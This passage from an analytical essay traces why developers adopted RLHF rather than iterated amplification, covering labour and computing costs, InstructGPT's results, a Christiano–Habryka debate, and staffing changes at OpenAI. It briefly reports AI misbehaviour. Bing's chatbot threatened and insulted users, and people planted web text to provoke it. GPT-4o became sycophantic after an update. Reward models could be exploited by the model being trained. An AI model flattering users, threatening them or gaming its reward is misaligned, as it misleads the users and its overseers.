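The practice of decomposing texts into pieces also survived. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) lists summaries of summaries, now usually called *hierarchical merging*, among the most popular techniques for very long texts. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) used it for books that exceeded a model's context window, with pieces of about 2,048 tokens. In both cases, a program prompts an already trained model to summarise the pieces and then merge the results. Nobody uses the intermediate summaries to help a person train the model, so there is no amplified overseer.

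Longer context windows probably help with some of the failures from 2021. A model given the whole chapter is more likely to recognise an invitation to dance. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* reports that merged summaries still contain unfaithful statements even with the best models, and that adding relevant parts of the original text makes them more accurate. This suggests that missing context caused some of the errors, so a developer who can avoid splitting a book has good reason to.

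But the context window limited only the model. Wu and colleagues split the books mainly so that labellers could judge summaries of text they hadn't read, and a longer context window doesn't help labellers read faster. A developer could train the model on short texts and hope that it also summarises long ones well. The 2021 trial gives this some support, since training on the opening of a book carried over to the rest. However, the team still needed people who had read the whole book to check whether it had worked.

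## Cost in computing and human labour

Wu and colleagues split books into parts largely to save their labellers' time, so decomposition can reduce the resources needed for training as well as increase them. Whether amplification takes more resources than RLHF depends on the computing used for each training example, the time a person spends on each judgement, and the number of judgements required. Amplification did well on some of these measures and badly on others, which a single total would hide.

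### What RLHF cost

An Atari training run in 2017 cost about $61. Christiano and colleagues used a cloud machine with one graphics processor (GPU) that cost about $700 a month, and a run took about a day, so the computing cost roughly $25. They estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of labour, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

Labour was this cheap because the reward model scored most of the footage. A run lasts 50 million steps and each clip covers 25 of them, so a person comparing all the footage in pairs would have to make a million comparisons. At four seconds each, the middle of the contractors' range of three to five, that would take about 1,100 hours and cost $8,000 at the same wage. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method cut human input by a factor of roughly a thousand. The exact factor depends on whether one counts the steps raters saw, about one in 180,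 or the answers they gave, one for every 9,000 steps. The team saw little point in reducing the number of labels further, since even free labels would only have cut the bill from $61 to $25.

Language models needed more computing and more human labour. The last row of the table is InstructGPT, the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these models and reports computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

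| Work | What people supplied | Computing or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Atari game, 2017 | 5,500 comparisons | About a day on one GPU |
| Style tasks with GPT-2, 2019 | 5,000 choices among four | 2 million practice outputs |
| Summaries with GPT-2, 2019 | 60,000 choices among four, per dataset | 2 million practice outputs |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | About 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model |
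| InstructGPT, 2022 | Written answers to 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | For the largest model, 4.9 petaflop/s-days of imitation and 60 of reinforcement learning |

The time per judgement grew faster than the number of judgements. Stiennon and colleagues say that their 2020 training set took thousands of labeller hours. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, almost 30 times as long as an Atari pair. Labellers had to read two summaries and write down what they took each to mean before they read the post. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. According to OpenAI, the project hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush.

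Testing the models also took human time. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared eleven pairs of systems on each of two summarisation datasets, with 1,024 texts per pair and three raters per text. The comparisons required about 68,000 judgements, more than half as many as the 120,000 used to train the two main models.

The teams found ways to get more from each hour of labelling. Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four outputs at once, so they had to read the source text only once to compare all four. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine 36, so 33,000 rankings gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, although the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72%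 to 77%, but they usually collected only one label per comparison. They also found that doubling the number of labels made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling the model's size added about 1.8.

GPT-3's pretraining, its training on a large body of text, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation and reinforcement learning together added less than 2% to that. Ouyang and colleagues say that the whole project, including data collection and experimental runs, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. A developer that already had a large language model could therefore add RLHF at little extra cost.

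### What amplification cost

In 2018, amplification used about twice as much computing per question as supervised learning because it had to produce the answers that X, the model being trained, learned from. To produce each answer, the system that Christiano and colleagues built called both X and H', the network that imitates the overseer, between three and ten times. It then trained X on that answer about ten times before discarding it, so producing an answer took about as long as learning from it. The elapsed training time was no longer, because a second machine produced the answers in parallel.

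Another shortcut made training about ten times faster. X processed the body of facts once and reused the result for many questions and all their subquestions. The same shortcut should help with a long design document, where most of the work is also in understanding the material.

Iterated amplification also needed few judgements. The program acting as overseer answered 6,000 queries for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path. H' produced the remaining examples. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn the same puzzles, at least 400 times the number of queries the overseer answered for shortest path.

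Christiano and colleagues expected this advantage to hold on realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it without help. They also expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions than the puzzles did. How many more is hard to guess, because both of their networks were trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model can learn a good deal from a few thousand examples, as GPT-2 did on the style tasks.

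A program did all the splitting, so the experiments say nothing about how long a person would take.

### Five hours against two thousand

A rough comparison requires a guess at the missing number, so this section assumes that a person takes five minutes to split a question and combine the replies.

- RLHF: 5,000 comparisons at 4 seconds each take 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours.
- Amplification: 24,000 decompositions at 5 minutes each take 120,000 minutes, or 2,000 hours.

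Amplification takes about 360 times as much human time in this comparison. It needs 4.8 times as many judgements, and each takes 75 times as long, so the time per judgement accounts for most of the gap. The total falls to 400 hours at one minute per decomposition and rises to 4,000 at ten minutes, the time Ought gave each participant in its relay experiment.

However, two-second clips of a video game are about the quickest thing a person can judge. 2,000 hours seems ordinary compared with the thousands of hours behind the 2020 summaries. It is about a year of full-time work for one person, and the participants in Ought's later experiments, who together worked 150 hours a week, could have supplied it in just over three months. Even at an assumed $50 an hour for skilled people, a trial on this scale would cost $100,000, which OpenAI could have afforded.

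### Why the tree does not have to be paid for

The estimate would be hopeless if people had to work through every subquestion themselves. Suppose that each question splits into five subquestions and that there are six levels of questions, with the easiest at the bottom. A person answering one top-level question in full would have to handle 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 questions. In general, with *b* subquestions per question and *d* levels, the number is

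(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

which grows exponentially with *d*. At five minutes each, one top-level answer would take about 325 hours, and 4,000 such answers would take 1.3 million.

Amplification avoids this by training X one level at a time. A person splits each question once and X already knows how to answer the five parts, so each training answer takes five minutes of human work, no matter how many levels are below it. With 4,000 examples at each of the six levels, people do 24,000 decompositions in 2,000 hours. Labour grows in proportion to the number of levels.

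If X is not accurate enough at one level, people must supply more examples there or spend longer checking its replies, though five minutes leaves little time for checking.

The book project saved human labour in a similar way. Wu and colleagues considered having people write all the lower summaries but judged this "prohibitively expensive", so they had models write them. But before a labeller could compare two summaries of a typical whole book, a model had to write about 220 shorter ones. The team limited this work for much of the project by starting with the opening passages, and sometimes reused summaries from older models.

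### Whether computing stood in the way

Iterated amplification calls a model many times for each answer, but the 2018 figures don't support the idea that this was too much for the hardware of the time. The overhead on small networks was twofold, which did not prevent further experiments.

The overhead might have mattered more for a large language model, and InstructGPT allows a rough check. Ouyang and colleagues trained the largest model on human-written answers 16 times over, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. If the twofold overhead carried over, amplification with the same number of answers would have taken about 10. If each answer had been used only once, the overhead would have been about elevenfold, because the computing needed to produce it would have been spread over one round of training instead of ten. But OpenAI accepted a large overhead for RLHF, whose reinforcement learning stage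 used 12 times as much computing as the imitation stage.

Amplification would probably have needed far more than 13,000 answers, which could have made computing a real expense. By the same arithmetic, a million answers used ten times each would take about 470 petaflop/s-days, or 13% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. That is too much for a casual experiment at full size, but a model with 6 billion parameters, like the smaller one in the book project, would need only about a thirtieth as much. Computing might have delayed the use of amplification in the largest models, but it can't explain why nobody carried out a convincing trial on smaller ones.

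The cost of skilled labour is a more plausible reason. A project that needs comparisons can hire dozens of contractors, test them and replace the weak ones. InstructGPT's labellers could generally skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise for it. An amplification project can't skip the hard questions, because answering them is its purpose. It needs people who understand the subject well enough to see which parts of a problem matter, and such people are fewer and charge more. If a realistic task needed ten times as many decompositions as the hardest puzzle, the estimate would rise to 20,000 hours, or ten years of one person's work. A laboratory might well hesitate to pay for that much work on a method that had not yet shown a measurable gain.

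### When judging is the expensive part

On tasks that are slow to judge, however, decomposition can make human labour much cheaper. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example as their method, which used decomposition.

OpenAI also said in 2020 that when answers take a lot of research to verify, collecting enough human evaluations for training "would take a long time", and it suggested giving people tools to help them judge faster. If checking one pair of answers took an hour, a dataset the size of the 2020 one would take about 65,000 hours. Amplification at 20,000 hours would then take less labour, provided that it worked. RLHF cost less in these years partly because developers used it on tasks that people could judge in seconds or minutes.

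These figures all date from 2022 or earlier, so they give only a rough idea of what amplification would cost a developer in 2026. The human time required is the part most likely to have fallen, because a capable model can do some of the overseer's work. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that a very sophisticated X might eventually choose the useful subquestions itself. If a model proposed each split and a person took an assumed 30 seconds to check it, 24,000 decompositions would take 200 hours rather than 2,000. Cost alone would be a weak reason to refuse a trial on that scale for a developer that can pay to pretrain a large model.

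This saving has a drawback, because the overseer's decisions also define a good answer for X. A developer who has a model make those decisions spends less on labour but gets less human judgement into the training. In thirty seconds, an overseer may be able to spot a foolish subquestion, but probably won't notice that an important one is missing.

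## Product value: the problem developers needed solved

A developer that could afford amplification still needed a reason to pay for it. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an *API*, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. RLHF suited a problem these customers had. The argument from product value has four premises:

1. GPT-3's customers wanted a model that follows instructions.
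2. Ordinary raters can judge whether an answer follows an instruction.
3. RLHF improves the qualities that raters can judge.
4. Amplification helps only where unaided raters cannot judge.

If all four claims are true, OpenAI had an immediate commercial use for RLHF and none for amplification, however useful amplification might become later. Most of the evidence comes from InstructGPT.

### What customers wanted from GPT-3

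GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often treated a request as the start of a document. Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, as though continuing a list of school exercises. InstructGPT began telling the story. The team chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but did not select the best output. GPT-3 could often do what customers wanted if they worded the prompt carefully or included examples.

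Contractors sorted a large set of customer prompts by purpose. In about 46% of them, customers asked the model to write something, and in another 11% they asked for ideas. Classification and question answering, which academic tests mostly measure, made up only about 18%.

These figures somewhat overstate the demand for instructions. The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try an early instruction-following model, and people give instructions to a model that accepts them. Customers rarely sent such prompts to the ordinary GPT-3, so the team had contractors write the first ones, basing some on uses people had described when applying for API access.

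But GPT-3 handled plain instructions badly, so customers had little reason to send it any. Prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 are a fairer test. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers on these prompts too, by a similar margin, so the improvement was useful to customers who had already adapted to the old model.

### What InstructGPT improved

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model answers to each prompt in a larger set, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their choices. Finally, PPO adjusted the imitation model to score well with the reward model on about 31,000 customer prompts. This stage needed no new human labels.

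Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when the team gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to perfect that prompt, so even customers who were good at writing prompts would have gained from the new model, though less than others.

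InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time, compared with 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summarising a document.

The labellers who judged these models had also supplied the training data, so the models might have learned only those labellers' tastes. To check this, the team used a second group of labellers who had produced none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

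The training tasks mattered as well as the training method. Other researchers had been teaching models to follow instructions with FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers to 13,000 prompts did slightly better than either of these models. So part of InstructGPT's advantage came from training on requests like those of real customers, which supervised fine-tuning could also use.

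### How well the raters could judge

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, the same rate researchers had reached among themselves on the much narrower task of summarising Reddit posts. That level of agreement is good enough to train on, but the labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted.

Some of the labellers' instructions also influenced the model too strongly. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there were too many factors to know and listed several, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Its developers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned to score it highly.

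Harm was harder to judge than helpfulness. The team first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because the answer depended too much on how someone would use the text. It then asked more specific questions, such as whether the text would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. During training, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user, which was the easiest quality to judge and the one customers noticed most. In the final tests, they prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers said they cared about more.

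Some customers were already asking for things that labellers could not judge well, so the premise about amplification is too strong. InstructGPT's labellers generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked, and the team measured invented facts only where a labeller could check the answer against a supplied text. In one of the paper's examples, InstructGPT gives a reasonable-sounding but not quite correct explanation of a list's purpose in a short program. A labeller with help from a model might have caught the mistake.

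A weaker premise is enough, however. Most of the requests were for writing and ideas, where a person could see a large improvement without help. OpenAI could leave difficult prompts out of the training data and still have a much better product to sell.

Customers also made RLHF easier to improve by giving its developers regular evidence from a product, which amplification did not have. They tried the early models and sent in new prompts, some of which the team used for the next round of training. Amplification would have needed a specially designed mix of questions and subquestions, which customers were unlikely to supply. Ouyang and colleagues placed the 2018 amplification paper among earlier alignment work on "small synthetic domains", in contrast to their own work on systems that real customers used, though they also called RLHF an important building block for amplification.

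### The cost in other abilities

A developer may refuse a method that makes its models better behaved but worse at other things. Alignment researchers call this loss an *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, and their first RLHF models did get worse at some tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with a few worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

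| Standard test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about a paragraph (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the team's remedy, which was to mix some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The model then trained to maximise

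E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

The first part is the reward for answer y to prompt x, minus the penalty for drifting from the imitation model, π_SFT. The new part, where z is a passage of pretraining text, also encourages the model to keep predicting ordinary text well. The team set γ to 27.8 and β to 0.02. It also tried raising β to 100 times the usual value on its smallest model, but this did not restore the lost scores and sharply reduced the reward.

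The remedy worked less well when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the repaired model scored 15.2. But the imitation model scored 15.8, so most of that loss occurred without any reinforcement learning. The lower scores were probably acceptable for OpenAI's purposes, because few customers were paying for tests of this type and labellers liked the repaired models about as much as the others.

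### From the safety team to the API

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started the team that applied RLHF to language models, and Christiano took it over when Irving left for DeepMind. Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the 2020 summarisation paper, came to lead the team members who wanted to put the method into production. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over his team. Lowe and Leike then led the InstructGPT project together. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers therefore turned the method into a product themselves, instead of only publishing it for a product group to find.

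In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the models had been in beta there for more than a year, and this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

It is less clear that this counts as adoption of RLHF. The version OpenAI put on the API in January 2021 had learned only from written demonstrations. OpenAI said in a footnote to the 2022 announcement that the new default models used the same human feedback data as the paper's models but a "slightly different training method", which it did not describe.

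Late in 2022, OpenAI gave more detail about how it had trained its various models. According to a commenter's summary on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post about one of these models, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a procedure it called FeedME. This procedure trains the model to imitate human-written answers and its own outputs that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. FeedME uses human judgement to choose the examples, but it does not train the model against a reward model. The default models of January 2022 may have used something similar.

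The clearest early case of adoption is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with a reward model and PPO and released on 28 November 2022. ChatGPT followed two days later. OpenAI trained it in much the same three stages as InstructGPT, but the written examples included conversations. Christiano believed that a team under John Schulman had built ChatGPT. Schulman was an author of the InstructGPT paper and had led the development of PPO.

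OpenAI seems to have sold instruction-following models trained without full RLHF for well over a year. This complicates the argument that RLHF was adopted for its product value. Customers clearly wanted models that followed instructions, but a simpler method might have given them most of that benefit.

### Would imitation have been enough?

In his 2023 retrospective, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning worked nearly as well and developers had cruder ways to fix the obvious faults. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented that he was very confused by this, because RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

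Christiano disagreed about what had changed. In his view, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it much easier to try. The underlying models had also improved considerably since GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed. He expected that a model trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka doubted that anyone could have produced such dialogues easily. He argued that RLHF lets a developer train for many different goals, while written examples give less control over the details. In particular, a developer needs to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier attempts. Christiano thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker.

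They also disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived anyway. Habryka pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of the same people worked there. He also recalled Christiano arguing in earlier conversations that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, more people who cared about capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka thought ChatGPT's success showed that this reasoning was wrong.

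Christiano replied that somebody was definitely going to do RLHF eventually. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so he would probably have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

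Habryka and Christiano disagreed partly about scale. Habryka credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Once it was clear that Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5%, but he did not agree that RLHF deserved most of the credit.

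### Comparing two models

To support his view, Christiano pointed to the difference between text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. He said the head-to-head comparisons he had seen suggested real but modest effects.

Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives one such comparison. Both models classified 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses as positive, negative or neutral. Given four worked examples, the older model was correct on 91.6% and the newer one on 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. With no examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about the same as the older one's with examples. The newer model was also much better at writing poems that had to rhyme or keep to a metre.

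The newer model was also wordier, averaging 42 words when asked for a one-sentence summary, compared with 23 for the older model. Scale thought the extra material was usually helpful, but recommended the older model to customers who valued brevity.

The big gain in classification without examples mattered commercially because it meant customers could say what they wanted. But Scale had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback for the new model and was using the comparison to advertise its own software. The tests were also small, and the training method may not have been the only difference, since commenters in the thread noted that OpenAI might have used newer data for text-davinci-003.

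In the InstructGPT paper's more controlled comparison, labellers preferred the largest RLHF model to the largest imitation model 73% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the view that imitation worked nearly as well, though the RLHF model benefited from 33,000 sets of rankings that weren't used to train the imitation model. A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the preferred answer was. The rate could be 73% even if most of the improvements were slight, and a slight improvement might not affect whether anyone paid for the product.

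### The trouble with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chat version of its search engine Bing, built on a model from OpenAI. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with users, insulted them and occasionally threatened them. Habryka thought this was what a chatbot looked like without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable".

He was relying on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Bing Chat. In a comment on the LessWrong post *bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned an early GPT-4 on sample dialogues, with no RLHF. Gwern noted that a Microsoft manager had publicly described the training without mentioning anything like ChatGPT's. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training.

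Gwern later added that the theory had been "confirmed". Microsoft announced in March 2023 that Bing ran on GPT-4, which an anonymous source had denied to Gwern. But we can't infer from the underlying model how Microsoft had fine-tuned it, and "more training" could mean several things.

Even if the guess is right, Bing is a poor test of imitation learning. The chatbot read web pages during conversations, and some users planted text online to provoke it. Another commenter observed that it often repeated itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's LaMDA of early 2022 did, although neither had used RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft did the supervised training badly. "Unviable" was also too strong, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the service running.

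Bing does show a weakness in Christiano's evidence, though. Comparisons on ordinary tasks measure typical answers, and a large company may care more about the worst ones. One commenter guessed that RLHF improves good responses only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well it avoids bad responses. That would reconcile the modest differences in Scale's tests with Habryka's view that RLHF removed a commercial obstacle. The commenter called the guess "pretty uninformed", but it seems the most plausible reading of the evidence.

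In a footnote added much later, Christiano wrote that he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with the alternatives. If he is right, product value explains why developers fine-tuned their models on human data, but not why they chose RLHF. They might have chosen it because it gave a further gain at little extra expense. Whether or not he is right, developers had much the same reason not to adopt amplification, because good dialogues and human comparisons were both cheaper ways to meet the demand.

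### Human preferences beside other rewards

During the argument with Habryka, Christiano mentioned that a sufficiently capable model might one day predict human judgements well enough that developers would not need to collect new ones. By 2025, developers were using several substitutes for human comparisons, but they still used human preferences.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a report on R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. For mathematics and programming, a program determined the reward by checking the final answer or running the code against tests. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because the model being trained might learn to exploit them. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, it used reward models meant to capture human preferences. In a fuller account in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek said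 the judgements used to train its reward model for helpfulness came from another of its own models, not from people.

Anthropic still listed human feedback among its training methods in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

Users can judge whether they like an answer, but the answers they like are not always good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company publicly reported that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

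## Model capability and staffing as explanations

Some researchers at OpenAI wanted amplification whether or not customers did, and the company could have paid for a serious trial. Two other possible explanations are that the language models of the time were too weak to help an overseer, and that the people who cared about amplification left too soon.

### A misjudgement of scale

In early 2023, in the discussion under his retrospective on RLHF, Christiano said his "big miscalculation" was expecting debate and decomposition to start working interestingly with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API. He wrote that he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude".

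OpenAI did not publish Curie's size, but outsiders usually estimate it at about 6.7 billion parameters, the size of the larger model in the 2020 summarisation work. A model a hundred times larger would have 670 billion parameters, whereas the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 26 times as many as Curie. OpenAI therefore already had a suitable model in 2020 by Christiano's original estimate, but not by his corrected one.

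Christiano made the correction in a comment thread and cited no experiment for it, so "two orders of magnitude" is probably a rough impression. But it was inconvenient for him to say, because he was explaining the argument he found most compelling against the value of his own work. The argument was that most of the follow-up to RLHF had worked poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working later, so researchers could have waited and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models.

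### What each method needs from the model

RLHF can start with a poor model as long as its outputs differ in quality. Suppose a model gives a good answer 20% of the time. If a rater compares two of its answers, exactly one will be good in 32% of cases, and her choice then provides a training signal for the reward model. Her choice between two bad answers can also help, since one may be worse than the other.

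Amplification needs replies that are good enough to build on. Suppose X, the model in training, answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time on its own. The overseer splits the question into three subquestions and needs all three replies to be right. If X's errors are independent and she can't spot them, the results are as follows:

| X's accuracy on each subquestion | Accuracy of the assisted answer | Effect of training X on it |
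|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | X gets worse |
| 74% | about 40% | No change |
| 90% | 73% | X gets much better |

A modest improvement in the model can therefore turn a harmful procedure into a very useful one. An overseer who notices bad replies or asks again can work with a weaker model, but the model's help wastes her time unless she does better with it than she would alone.

In the 2018 puzzles, X could begin with random answers and still learn because the program acting as overseer could answer the easiest questions without X. But even the easiest question about a real document requires an understanding of English, which X would have to have learned in its earlier training.

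In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving recalled that he, Christiano and Amodei had worked on safety methods with thought experiments and toy mathematical models. They then wanted to try methods in which people and machines talk problems through, so they had to move to language models.

RLHF also required a minimum level of model capability. Christiano's disappointing mid-2017 prototype, built with help from Alec Radford, came before transformers, the design behind the GPT models. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running record of what it has read. RLHF worked for simple style tasks with a 774-million-parameter model in 2019 and for summaries with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in 2020. If Christiano's later estimate is right, amplification needed a model several hundred times larger than that.

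Christiano planned an amplification prototype for the end of 2018, but his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Correcting for that moves the due date to around early 2021. OpenAI's book-summarising project, a form of iterated amplification, came out that year and is presumably the prototype he had in mind. That leaves the question of why a more ambitious version did not follow.

### Critiques from larger and smaller models

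After Christiano left, his old team at OpenAI measured how much a model's help depends on its capability. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to point out flaws in such summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

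The team first tested whether critiques help people. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the strongest model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

Labellers might have accepted bad criticisms, so the team also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Assisted labellers found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of assisted labellers' criticisms valid, and 73% of unassisted labellers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound as usual. Unassisted labellers usually missed the flaw even though the task took them only about ten minutes at most, so people can miss a lot even where RLHF assumes that they can judge.

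The five models differed most when they revised their own summaries. Revision clearly helped the larger models but did little or nothing for the smaller ones. When they could not keep the original summary, the smallest models were exceptionally bad at revising it in response to a critique. Revising an answer is close to one round of amplification, but the smaller models' revisions were no better to train on than their original answers. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had "only recently reached a scale where critiquing on realistic tasks is possible".

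These results support Christiano's general claim, but they can't confirm his number. The team ranked the five models by how well they predicted the labellers' writing, not by number of parameters, because the models had been trained on different bodies of text. No one split a question into subquestions. The trend was also less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. The team had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

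The critiques may not have contributed much to the revisions. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Making several revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked better still.

One finding suggests that larger models alone would not have been enough to make iterated amplification work. In summarization tasks, models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, and this gap did not shrink as they became more capable. An overseer can use only what a model puts into words, so a stronger model may help her much less than its ability to judge answers would suggest.

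By 2022, however, weak models were no longer a good reason not to experiment. Saunders and colleagues reported that the publicly available InstructGPT models could criticise answers well without special training. They concluded that large models could already help people evaluate answers, and suggested training a model on these assisted evaluations as a next step.

### Who left OpenAI

Few people at OpenAI were committed to amplification and debate, and several left within a short time. Irving, who led its Reflection Team according to Clearer Thinking (2024), moved to DeepMind after the 2019 language-model paper. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", who planned a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic, which Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Amodei,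 also joined.

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, after which neither of the two people who had worked on both original papers was still there. Later that year he told Filan that he had spent years mostly writing code and that "now I just stare at whiteboards".

RLHF lost the same people as iterated amplification, but it survived because Ryan Lowe's group was already preparing it for the API and could continue without them. Amplification had no group with customers to serve. This is the best evidence for the staffing explanation, since a research programme without a product depends much more on the people who believe in it.

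It is harder to say how much each departure set back amplification. Amodei had been vice president of research and, by his own account, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he can't have had much time for amplification.

Amodei may also have seen less need for amplification. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled arguing with him in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model trained on good behaviour would continue to behave well as it grew. Amodei thought it would. Irving doubted this, because none of the training data would come from systems beyond human level. If Amodei was right, much of the case for amplification disappears. This is only Irving's memory of the disagreement, but it suggests that Amodei might not have made amplification a priority even if he had stayed.

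Christiano had doubts about relying on decomposition alone. He told Filan that nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into simpler ones, because someone has to go and look. A network absorbs many such facts in training, and people who only break down questions can't match it without those facts.

He was therefore considering a different method, *imitative generalization*, in which training produces a reference manual. People take the manual as true and use it when they break down a task, and training improves the manual based on how well they then predict the data. But he thought this wouldn't go far enough if the manual was ordinary text. A network might contain a simulation described by a billion numbers, or have learned that a certain curve is often part of a book, and both are hard to write down usefully. It isn't clear that he would have built a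 larger version of the 2018 system if he had stayed at OpenAI.

### The work that continued elsewhere

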